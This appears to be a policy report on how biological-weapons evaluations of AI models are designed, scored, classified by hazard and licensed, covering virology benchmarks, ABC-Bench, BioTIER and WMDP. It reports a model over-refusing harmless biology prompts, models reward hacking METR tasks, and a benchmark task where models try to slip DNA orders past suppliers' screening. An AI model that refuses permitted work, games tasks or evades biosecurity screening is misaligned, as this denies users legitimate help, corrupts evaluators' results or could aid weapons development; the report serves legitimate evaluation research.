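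Scores have kept rising. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in November 2025. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in June without OpenAI's Codex harness. In July SecureBio released a second version of the test with 279 questions, and Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no image. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 52% each. Experts had averaged 21.1% on these questions.

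Scores on the virology test do not show that the best open models have caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol, because SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the test's second version existed and included the image questions in its main results. Comparability is one of the test's selling points, and TakeoverBench chose it because developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, but developers use different subsets and settings. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers report the same benchmarks in different ways, including the virology test.

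The test still separates weak models from strong ones. The model tested in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored roughly the same as the human experts, far below the current leaders. But the test doesn't separate the leaders well from one another. Each of its 107 questions is worth almost a percentage point, so GLM-5.2's lead over Beam amounts to about five questions, and a new set of similar questions could easily reverse their order. This ranking matters less for decisions about safeguards than the comparison with experts. The leading models all beat the experts by a wide margin, so another high score gives a developer little new reason to act.

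Somebody therefore has to write harder questions, but Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that private test makers will write too few. In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models, so makers have to replace questions as AI improves. Let *B* be the validity of a test, *V(B)* its value to society, *I* the investment in it and *C(I)* the cost. Society gains from more investment until *V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)*, the point at which the last dollar spent brings in a dollar of value. A private maker captures only a fraction α of that value, so it stops at a lower level of investment, where *αV′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)*.

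The result depends on α being less than one, which is plausible for safety tests, since the public benefits from a good test without paying for it. The model doesn't show how large the shortfall is. SecureBio wrote a second version of its test, but it also has grants and government contracts. An evaluator whose only income is from licences would be tempted to keep selling the old questions, especially while customers want scores they can compare with last year's.

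### What a high score says about weapons risk

Harder questions would not solve every problem with such tests. For Epoch AI, Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' biological evaluations and asked whether they measure the risk that an amateur could develop a weapon. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than two other popular benchmarks, WMDP and LAB-Bench. WMDP often resembles a science quiz. LAB-Bench includes a section in which models look for errors that the test builders inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The virology test instead targets *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people rarely write down.

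Ho and Berg think that even for the virology test, low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that fails probably adds little danger, but one that passes may still be of little use to an amateur, who also needs manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory. Developers described most of their other evaluations so briefly that outsiders could not tell what they measured. Ho and Berg accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, but doubt that this explains all the omissions.

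SecureBio partly answers the objection about amateurs by arguing that tutorials, manuals and AI models can take a beginner to the point where an experiment fails for no obvious reason. The test covers the problems people then get stuck on without an expert. This is a good reason to take the scores seriously, but it doesn't show how many beginners would get that far or could carry out the advice they receive.

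Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to adopt stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations could not rule out the danger. Their point about low scores has become more important since June 2025, because the virology test was most useful when a low score could clear a model, and leading models now score too high for that.

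To learn more, researchers would have to watch people work in a laboratory with and without a model's help. Ho and Berg suggest that developers might run such studies at regular intervals, such as every six months, rather than for each release. They also warn that a study can exaggerate the danger if the task is too simple or the laboratory comes fully equipped, and may miss some of the danger if it is much shorter than a real attempt would be. Because no release has to wait for such a study, no single developer has a strong reason to commission one. A pooled fund or a government is a more natural buyer.

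### What ABC-Bench adds

Agentic tests, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, are a cheaper way to make evaluations more realistic. ABC-Bench has three tasks, each corresponding to one step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. In the first, the model designs pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join together. In the second, it tries to get such pieces past suppliers' safety checks. In the third, it writes code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids.

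The builders paid biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours. The paper reports 34 scored attempts, so the payments for them came to only $6,800. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.33 on DNA design, 0.22 on the safety checks and 0.20 on the robot. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00. But the human scores are probably too low, because all three tasks involve programming, and a biologist would normally design DNA with a dedicated tool instead of writing a script. *ABC-Bench* acknowledges this and recommends letting experts use their usual tools in future. It also says early feedback would probably have helped them spend their time better.

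The team also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, which few customers would pay for before every release. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for the robot, and a human assistant passed any error messages back to the model until the code ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better than it had in simulation, where it had less help and didn't always check its own work.

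ABC-Bench shows, as a question set cannot, that models can carry out some technical steps. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* stresses that the three tasks cover a narrow part of the route and that many barriers lie outside them. The suite is also small, with at most ten variations of each task. By November 2026, 11 of the 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison had solved all ten DNA design problems at least once in three tries.

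Reflection's results also show why the choice of summary score matters. On the task about safety checks, Beam averaged 27.9% across its attempts, but 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted. Evaluators should report both scores. Customers who want to rank models will prefer the average because it is more stable, but a person planning harm needs only one good attempt, if they can tell which one it is.

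### How a fixed fee can starve elicitation

The last design choice is the budget, which can change a result as much as the questions do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test on simulated computer networks in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on each attempt from 10 million to 100 million *tokens*, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. The harness also matters. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep relevant information available during long tasks.

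Staff time spent reviewing a model's work can change its score just as much. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

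Suppose an evaluator charges a fixed fee of $120,000 to run 40 long tasks ten times each. Tokens cost $5 per million, and having someone read a transcript costs $50. These figures are invented.

| | Small budget, transcripts read | Small budget, transcripts unread | Large budget, transcripts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 10 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Setup and report | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
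| Tokens for 400 attempts | $20,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Reading 400 transcripts | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Profit or loss | $30,000 profit | $50,000 profit | $150,000 loss |

An evaluator earns the most by setting a low token limit and not reading the transcripts, but both make the result less accurate. If nobody reads the transcripts, reward hacking can inflate the score and make the model look too capable, which gives the developer good reason to object. A low token limit makes the model look less capable than it is, and therefore safer. A developer in a hurry has little reason to object to that, so this error is more likely to go uncorrected.

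As a compromise, the evaluator in the example could repeat five of the tasks four times each with 100 million tokens. This would cost $10,000 for the tokens and $1,000 for reading the transcripts, and the evaluator would still make a profit of $19,000. If scores on the five tasks rose sharply, the report would have to present the main result as a lower bound. A better contract would set a fixed price for the staff, bill tokens at cost, and include an agreement to keep raising the limit on a sample of tasks until scores level off or the money runs out.

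Some developers supply the computing themselves, which removes the largest cost in the table. Evaluators still have to limit staff costs, and they may run out of time. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week, which leaves little time to repeat long tasks after finding a fault in the harness.

OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. This helps small evaluators, who can't afford to build a new harness for every model. They should still try their own harness on some tasks, since the developer may not have thought of everything a determined user would try. The 59% figure comes from cybersecurity, where a model can often tell whether an attack has worked and keep trying. A larger budget may help less in biology, where a model often gets no such feedback.

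### Firms that sell both training data and tests

A supplier can also influence a score before the test begins, by selling training data to the developer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) raises this concern about companies such as Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models with private tests. Such a company could deliberately choose questions that suit its customers, but the paper argues that bias can arise even if everyone is honest. If the same experts write example answers for training and later judge the models, they may prefer the model that has learned to write like them.

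Bansal and Maini tested this idea with two imaginary companies, one with GPT-4o as its expert staff and the other with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. They then trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answer to every question. Claude chose the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time, and GPT-4o chose the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time.

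The experiment doesn't establish Bansal and Maini's conclusion that both judges were biased towards their own copy. GPT-4o's choices split 407 to 396, which is consistent with chance. The two judges clearly disagreed, by almost 12 percentage points, but nobody knows which copy was better. GPT-4o may have been the only biased judge if Claude's copy was better, while all the bias was Claude's if the copies were equally good. A third judge with no connection to either copy would have helped distinguish these cases.

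The simulation probably also exaggerates the effect. A single AI model writes more uniformly than a large group of human experts, so its style is easier to learn and recognise. The effect also depends on judges choosing the answer they like better, so it is much less of a threat to a test with a fixed answer key, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Bansal and Maini note that they don't see the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

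The concern is still reasonable, and researchers could test it on real companies. They could compare how the models of a company's customers rank on its private test with how the same models rank on tests from evaluators who sell no training data. If the customers' models did better only on the company's own test, that would be good evidence of bias. Outsiders can run this check only if they know who the customers are, which they could learn if evaluators published their financial ties, as Bansal and Maini propose.

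SecureBio has a similar overlap. Its refusal test, BioTIER, uses the same classification of dangerous topics as its advice to developers, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. A developer that follows the advice will probably do well on the test even if the classification has gaps. BioTIER is therefore a good way to check whether a developer has followed the advice, but checking the advice itself would require a refusal test written by someone else.

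## Sorting biological material by how dangerous it is

An evaluator in biology has to decide who may see each of its questions, each answer key and each answer a model gives. If it sorts this material too loosely, it may leak something that helps a person build a weapon. If it sorts too strictly, outside scientists can't check its work, and customers pay for protection the material doesn't need.

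### Before and after an item is written

Before anyone writes a question, the evaluator should decide what its experts must never write, because a question that was never written can't be stolen. A good candidate for exclusion is any question whose answer would be new. If an expert has to devise a dangerous method to fill in the answer key, the evaluator has created the hazard it wanted to measure. The list of exclusions should stay general, since a detailed list of the worst ideas in biology would itself be dangerous.

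Excluding dangerous material makes it harder to test the abilities most worth measuring. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommends testing first for abilities that could lead to harm on the scale of a pandemic, but evaluators should be most reluctant to write direct questions about those abilities. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), writing for SecureBio, advised the US standards agency NIST that tests for these abilities may need secure environments, or proxy tasks where a secure environment isn't possible.

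The experts then need a briefing on what to avoid and where to write. They shouldn't draft questions in email or in a public chatbot. If a draft moves towards an excluded subject, they should stop and call the evaluator. Rejected drafts need the same protection as finished items because they could still be useful to a thief. The Virology Capabilities Test dropped well over a hundred questions that failed review.

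Once a draft exists, its author proposes a class and gives a reason. It helps to consider how many people the answer could harm, how much it adds to what a textbook or web search offers, and how much skill a person would need to use it. Alarming words are a poor guide to danger. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compares how often models refuse routine biological tasks with how often they refuse tasks that conceal a hazard. Models that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), and LatchBio concludes that surface wording triggers both. The correlation could also mean that some models are more cautious about all of biology. But many routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", so sorting by keyword would restrict a lot of ordinary work and miss hazards described in plain language.

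A second reviewer should then classify the item without seeing the author's choice. If each reviewer overlooks one dangerous item in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook only one in a hundred. Experts from the same field share blind spots, so the real figure will be higher. More reviewers also mean more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless items, and one flag is enough to restrict an item, about 14% of harmless items will be restricted. When reviewers disagree, the stricter class should apply for a fixed period, such as two weeks, until someone with no role in sales decides.

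The class determines how the evaluator stores an item, who runs it and which customers can have it. The class and these rules should be open to change, because a journal may publish the answer or a test may show that a model gives much better help than expected. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sorts information about biological evaluations into public, trusted-network and private tiers, and marks many entries as able to change tier depending on the results. For example, evaluators should normally name the models they tested, but not if the name would point people to an exploitable weakness.

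Lowering a class is easy to neglect. The US government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, with stricter rules for a top tier. Wells, Grisham and Parker point out in *Trimming tiers* that the government has published criteria for adding an agent to that tier but no clear steps for removing one. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving every restriction a review date, when someone must either relax it or give a reason for renewing it.

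### Why answers and collections can be worse than questions

Anyone can ask how to do something dangerous, but the answer is usually hard to work out. An answer that experts have checked is more useful than one from an internet forum because the reader doesn't have to find out by trial and error whether it works. A model's correct answer can be even more dangerous than the answer key, because a capable model may add details that the key leaves out or solve a problem that the expert considered too hard. Since nobody has classified this new material, evaluators should put a model's answers in at least the same class as the answer key until someone has read them.

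A collection can be dangerous even if every item in it is harmless. For example, a hundred questions about one long, difficult procedure might each have a textbook answer, but together they would show which steps the procedure includes, their order, and where experts expect people to fail. A reader would otherwise need years of training to pick those hundred facts out of millions. Modular suites are more likely to create this danger because their builders choose separate tests that together cover one route to an attack.

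A bank of 400 items contains 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million groups of three, too many for reviewers to check. They can instead label each item with the stage of work it concerns. The Frontier Model Forum divides tests of hazardous knowledge into six broad stages. If the items meant for one customer cover every stage in detail, reviewers can move some of them into a stricter class to leave a gap in what that customer receives. Together, the labels form an index to the most dangerous parts of the bank, so that index belongs in the strictest class.

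### BioTIER's three classes

SecureBio's refusal test, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), contains the most developed public classification of biological material by danger. It sorts 542 prompts by who should be able to get an answer from a model.

| Class | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from researchers who check that filtering has worked |
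| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everybody |

SecureBio developed the classes with partners including the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It divided each class into themes and each theme into narrower categories. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt had to pass three rounds of review, and the reviewers had to agree on it. SecureBio then used AI models to look for gaps in coverage and had the experts fill them. Some prompts name no pathogen, so that a model can't pass by reacting to names. The harmless class includes general questions about risky subjects because mistakes are most likely at the boundary.

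Agreement among reviewers is some evidence, but not proof, that they drew the boundary in the right place. Marshall and colleagues concede that the classification involves subjective judgement. Evaluators that copy the method should record the reviewers' first votes, because prompts that initially split the reviewers are more worth rechecking.

The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. A jury of three AI models, including some of those under test, judged whether each response contained what the user had asked for. Refusal rates on the 398 prompts in the two restricted classes ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The highest rate among models with downloadable weights was 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of restricted prompts, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. The harmless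 prompts it refused were mostly close to the boundary with the restricted classes.

A developer can raise a model's refusal rate on restricted prompts without making it refuse many harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July 2026, and it still answered almost all the harmless prompts. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same period. Developers can change the filters around a model without changing its name, so a customer shouldn't rely on a score that's several months old.

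Only 10 of the 398 restricted prompts drew refusals from every model in at least seven of ten tries. Nine of those were in the strictest class, which suggests that SecureBio's experts and the AI developers at least agree about the extremes. But some models refuse the two restricted classes at similar rates. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives refusal rates of 62.9% for the strictest class and 67.3% for the dual-use class, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer that wants to serve verified scientists needs a model or filter that separates the two classes much better.

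Strict refusals at one company also do little to stop other companies' models from answering. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strong safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive models are free to download. But the test counts any substantive answer, right or wrong, so these figures are an upper limit on how much useful information the models provided.

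BioTIER needs no answer key, which removes one of the most dangerous parts of a suite. But running its 398 restricted prompts ten times on 52 models produces almost 207,000 responses, and the most permissive model alone gave about 3,750 substantive answers. SecureBio plans to score the quality of such answers. It will then know which ones are correct, and its files will contain something close to an answer key.

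Together, the results also contain a hazard that no single prompt does. Most of the models answered every prompt on one theme, which the paper identifies only by a code. Naming the theme would tell readers which dangerous subject almost no developer has protected. Developers need the name to close the gap, so it should go to them and not to the public.

### How WMDP made its questions safe to publish

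BioTIER's prompts are available only to developers and verified researchers. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to build a test of hazardous knowledge that anyone could download. They published 4,157 multiple-choice questions, 1,520 about biology and the rest about cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions were also meant for research on *unlearning*, which means removing knowledge from a model after training.

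The team immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked every remaining biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with US export controls.

To keep the questions useful, the team wrote three kinds of proxies. In the locksmith example from earlier, the dangerous skill would be opening one particular bank's safe. A *precursor* question is about something a burglar would have to learn first, such as how that family of locks works. A *neighbour* question is about a similar but less sensitive safe. A *component* question is about one part of the job, such as drilling through hardened steel.

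Li and colleagues also checked whether the proxies worked. They used 122 sensitive biology questions removed during screening as a private test. Two models scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is better evidence than most builders of proxies provide, but it is limited. With 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by about eight percentage points in either direction. Both models were also small and weak by current standards, and a proxy that works for them may fail for a model that can reason through a long problem.

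Critics have mostly objected to the format. Ho and Berg's complaint that WMDP often resembles a science quiz is fair, and Li and colleagues made a related point themselves. Many of the biology questions came from openly available papers, so a model may have memorised the answers without understanding them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security adds that written questions can't test specialised biological models, which produce genetic or protein sequences instead of text. The test also left little room to measure improvement, since GPT-4 already answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly in 2024.

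WMDP has lasted longer as a test of unlearning, where a low score is the goal. *ICCU* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method, still uses a version with 1,273 biology questions. To measure what the best models can do, evaluators have moved to harder material and restricted access to it. The public can no longer inspect most of the questions, but builders who don't have to publish their questions can rely less on proxies.

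### What a proxy costs

A proxy is useful only if scores on it predict scores on the dangerous task. If the two sets of scores have correlation *r* across models, and scores on the dangerous task have standard deviation σ, the typical prediction error is σ√(1 − *r*²). With a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 15 points, that error is 9 points, which is small enough to separate weak models from strong ones but too large to decide whether a model has just crossed a threshold.

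The correlation between proxy scores and dangerous capability can also change. If a developer removes hazardous papers from its training data, the model may remain excellent at the harmless task but become poor at the dangerous one, so the proxy overestimates the danger. If someone trains a model specifically on the dangerous subject, the proxy can underestimate it. Proxy scores also provide almost no information about safeguards, because a model has no reason to refuse a harmless task. An evaluator that sells a proxy suite as a complete safety test is therefore exaggerating what the suite measures.

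The remedy is to keep a small set of direct items under the strictest protection and use it to recheck the proxies for each new generation of models. Customers can then ask for the latest correlation between proxy and direct scores, how many items and models it is based on, and whether any of those models were trained on filtered data. An evaluator with no direct items can still report that a model is good at the harmless task, but has to rely on expert judgement for claims about the dangerous one.

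### Proposed levels for pathogen data

The same sorting problem arises for the data developers use to train specialised biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five *biosecurity data levels*. These levels are not law, and they would apply only to newly created data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
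|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biology | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known strains | Screening in advance |

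At the top two levels, scientists would run their code on a secure computer system that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. This resembles a hosted evaluation.

Some evidence suggests that restricting data works. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and both models then did poorly on tasks about viruses. But the levels are based on the assumption that detailed laboratory measurements are what makes data dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict how well viruses thrive from genetic sequences alone. If such predictions become common, the levels would need revision, because level 1 data may deserve more protection than the scheme gives it.

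The proposal is useful to evaluators mostly as a model of good rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want definitions so clear that two people would sort the same data the same way. They criticise existing US rules that require scientists to judge what they can "reasonably" anticipate from an experiment. They also want a neutral body to make the decisions, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. An evaluation company can copy most of this on a small scale by writing down examples for each class and keeping its sales staff out of the final decision. The levels might also apply directly to an evaluator if it paid a laboratory for new measurements to use as an answer key.

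The main worry about the scheme is that it could delay the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the early days of that pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but scientists may need the restricted data to recognise the outbreak in the first place. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls it an open question whether the restrictions should cover only data on human pathogens. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, want governments to keep the restrictions narrow and reassess them regularly.

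### What export law requires

Export law sets minimum restrictions however an evaluator classifies its material. The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the export of certain technology, including information needed to develop or produce controlled items such as listed pathogens. Showing such information to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. An evaluator may therefore need a government licence to let an employee who is a foreign national read an answer key.

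*§ 734.7 Published*, the current federal text on eCFR, exempts unclassified technology from the regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide from a US national laboratory, shows that the definition also mentions computer-readable datasets. A test set can thus be exempt if the evaluator posts it on an open website, but may need a licence if the evaluator instead sends it privately to one foreign customer. The exemption protects ordinary science, but the more careful way of sharing can carry heavier legal duties. The exemption also applies regardless of how dangerous the information is, so legal permission to publish is not evidence that publishing is wise.

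Price also used to affect whether material counted as published. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a consulting firm sold technical manuals for about $15,000 each when publishing one cost about $500. The regulations applied because the price was above the cost of reproduction and distribution. The current text accepts subscriptions as publication if any individual can buy them without restriction. A suite that an evaluator licenses only to vetted customers doesn't meet that condition, regardless of its price.

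Research partners can't rely on a blanket exemption either. The Code of Federal Regulations section *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) exempts results that researchers intend to publish, but not controlled technology they receive to do the research. A university group that borrows a secret answer key may be free to publish its findings but still need permission to share the key with a foreign colleague.

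The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation and the UK's export controls have comparable rules. They also cover listed technology, including electronic transfers, with exceptions for information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Many national lists of pathogens follow the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate their export controls. BioTIER tags prompts about pathogens on the US and Australia Group lists. These tags make it easy to find items that a lawyer should see, but a question isn't controlled merely because it names a listed pathogen, and a dangerous question may not name one.

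### How money distorts the sorting

Customers are likely to find a question about a notorious pathogen more realistic than one about a harmless relative, even if both test the same skill. An evaluator that charges more for its strictest class has a financial incentive to produce more dangerous material. It can instead charge the same price for every class and require a written explanation of why a safer item wouldn't measure the same ability. Customers can also ask for evidence that the dangerous version predicts something the safer version doesn't.

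Experts face a similar temptation if the evaluator pays them per accepted item. Difficult questions are easy to find in dangerous subjects, and an expert who flags their own draft as dangerous loses the fee. Paying by the hour, or paying in full for flagged drafts, removes that penalty cheaply. WMDP cost a little over $200,000, or roughly $48 per published question. At that rate, paying in full for all 122 withheld biology questions would have cost about $6,000.

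Lists of dangerous topics for filtering training data are also products. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing everything in BioTIER's strictest class from the data. The seller of such a list has a reason to make it long, because customers will blame the seller for a missing dangerous topic but may never notice the ordinary science that a broad entry removes.

*The WMDP Benchmark* shows how much harmless knowledge a model can lose when it is trained to forget dangerous material. Li and colleagues used papers behind the benchmark's biology questions to mark what a small model called Zephyr-7B should forget. Its score on those questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its scores on college biology and a broad test of general knowledge hardly changed, but its score on basic virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. The choice of papers contributed to that drop,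 but so did the use of general encyclopedia articles to show the model what to keep, since these taught it little about harmless virology. Anyone who buys a filtering list should still test the filtered model on the most closely related harmless subjects, because an overall average can hide the damage.

Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development. Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the classification or the analysis, but they don't name the companies. Since SecureBio publishes a ranking of developers' models, it should also disclose which of those developers helped fund BioTIER.

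Commercial pressure can lead an evaluator to classify material too strictly as well as too loosely. A strict class makes a suite look important and keeps competitors away from it. It also hides weak work, because few people will see a badly written question labelled too dangerous to share. One remedy is to base the class only on danger, and to use a separate label for harmless items kept private for other reasons, such as preventing contamination or protecting licence income. The label should state the reason. Another remedy is to give an outside biologist access to a random sample from every restricted class, including the strictest.

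### Sorting a bank of 400 items

A fictional evaluator sorts its 400 test items into four classes. Anyone may see Open items. Controlled items go to vetted customers, who may run them in-house. The evaluator runs Sealed items itself and returns only scores. It deletes items in the last class, along with every draft and backup, and keeps only a count of them. Until someone reviews them, answer keys and models' answers are classed one level above the question, but no higher than Sealed.

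| Class | Authors' choice | After second review | After review as a set | After trial run | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 210 | 206 | 201 | 201 | 201 |
| Controlled | 140 | 138 | 135 | 130 | 130 |
| Sealed | 50 | 52 | 60 | 65 | 40 |
| Deleted | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 29 |

In the second review, 62 items change class, though the totals barely change. Reviewers raise 22 items from Open to Controlled and 12 from Controlled to Sealed. They lower 18 from Controlled to Open and 6 from Sealed to Controlled. They also delete four items whose answers would have been new. The briefing should have prevented such items, so the evaluator rewrites it before commissioning anything else.

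Next, the reviewers label the items by stage and look at each class as a whole. They find two groups of items that together reveal too much, and break them up by moving five Open items to Controlled and eight Controlled items to Sealed. In a trial run, a strong model without safeguards goes well beyond the answer key on five Controlled items, so these become Sealed too.

In the last step, the evaluator finds safer items that predict the score almost as well as 25 of the 65 Sealed items, and deletes those 25. A sales department would resist this, but the evaluator can still license 331 items and offer hosted tests on the remaining 40 Sealed items. It also needs some of those 40 to check whether its safer items still work on next year's models.

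An outside biologist then reads 20 of the 130 Controlled items and thinks six of them should be Open. At that rate, 39 items in the whole class would have too strict a label, though with such a small sample the true number could be from about 15 to 70. Even 15 would justify going through the class again.

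## Writing the licence

The fictional evaluator that sorted its 400 items deleted 29. It can license 331 of the remaining 371 and has to run the other 40 itself. It could also keep the 331 and sell only hosted tests. This choice affects almost every other term of the contract.

### Delivering the files or hosting the test

Suppose the evaluator charges $200,000 a year for a copy of the suite and $40,000 for each hosted run. A developer that tests two finished models a year saves $120,000 by choosing hosted runs. A developer that wants to test 12 intermediate versions would pay $480,000 for hosting, so it will ask for a copy instead. Providing a copy also saves the evaluator the staff time and computing power that each hosted run takes.

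Delivering copies of the suite to customers increases the risk of a leak. If each customer's copy has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, five copies have about a 26% chance of at least one leak in three years. A leak also hurts the customers who kept their promises, because their scores become less trustworthy.

Hosting the tests makes it harder for the developer to check the results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test can require full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubrics. Evaluators that host their tests usually withhold the rubrics, which developers have good reason to want. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. A biology suite could easily contain many errors as well.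 An outside expert whom both sides accept could read the answer key at the evaluator's office and rule on disputed items, so that the developer gets its check without receiving a copy of the key.

Even a hosted test has to send its questions to the developer's model. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs abstract reasoning tests, requires every developer to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the developer stores none of the test data. It still calls its main test set "semi-private" because some items may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

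In June 2026 this condition conflicted with Anthropic's decision, made as a safety measure, to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable new models for at least 30 days, with no zero-retention option. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch, under pressure from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. ARC Prize runs on donations, so it could refuse without losing a fee. A commercial evaluator would find refusing harder, so it should settle the retention terms before it signs anything else.

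### What each side wants

| Clause | Seller | Buyer | Public | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be a customer | Many buyers who don't leak | Quick approval | Vetting by someone outside sales | A customer passes the files to an unvetted partner |
| Permitted use | Tests of named models | Tests at every stage of development | Results that inform safeguards | A team chooses its training method by the suite's scores |
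| Training | A complete ban | No penalty for accidents | Scores that reflect real ability | Someone adds test items to the training data |
| Answers | To keep the key | To check the scoring | Few copies, but also few errors | An employee copies the key for colleagues |
| Copies and deletion | Few copies, and proof of deletion | Normal backups | No forgotten copies | An old backup outlives the licence |
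| Staff access | A short list of names | Freedom to move staff around | Testers who don't also train the model | A tester shares a login with the training team |
| Publication | Freedom to publish | Time to protect its secrets | Bad results as well as good ones | The developer holds up an unfavourable report |
| Incident notice | Early news of leaks | Early news of faulty tests | Both, in time to act on them | Either side stays silent until after a release |
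| Liability | The full cost of a new suite | A low cap | Prevention, since money can't undo an outbreak | The party at fault refuses to pay |

### Vetting customers

Evaluators can borrow a vetting scheme for specialised biological models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for NTI, sorts these tools into four risk levels and sets different rules for downloading a tool and for using a version its owner hosts.

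| Risk level | Who may download the tool | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The rules for hosted versions are looser because the owner can monitor how people use the tool and revoke their access. The checks become stricter as the risk rises. For a level 2 download, the owner confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation. At level 3, the owner might also hold a video call and look for publications. At level 4, the owner might ask for grant documents or speak to a second person at the institution. The scheme draws on six case studies, further interviews and a workshop, so it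 reflects expert opinion rather than a measurement of how many malicious applicants the checks would stop.

The scheme suits university groups and start-ups better than an evaluator's main customers, the large AI developers, which would easily pass a check of their identity and purpose. The greater risk is what a developer's staff later do with the files, so an evaluator should also ask whether the company sells training data, and whether it releases model weights, because nobody can recall a public model that has learned the answers. The licence should end automatically if another company buys the customer.

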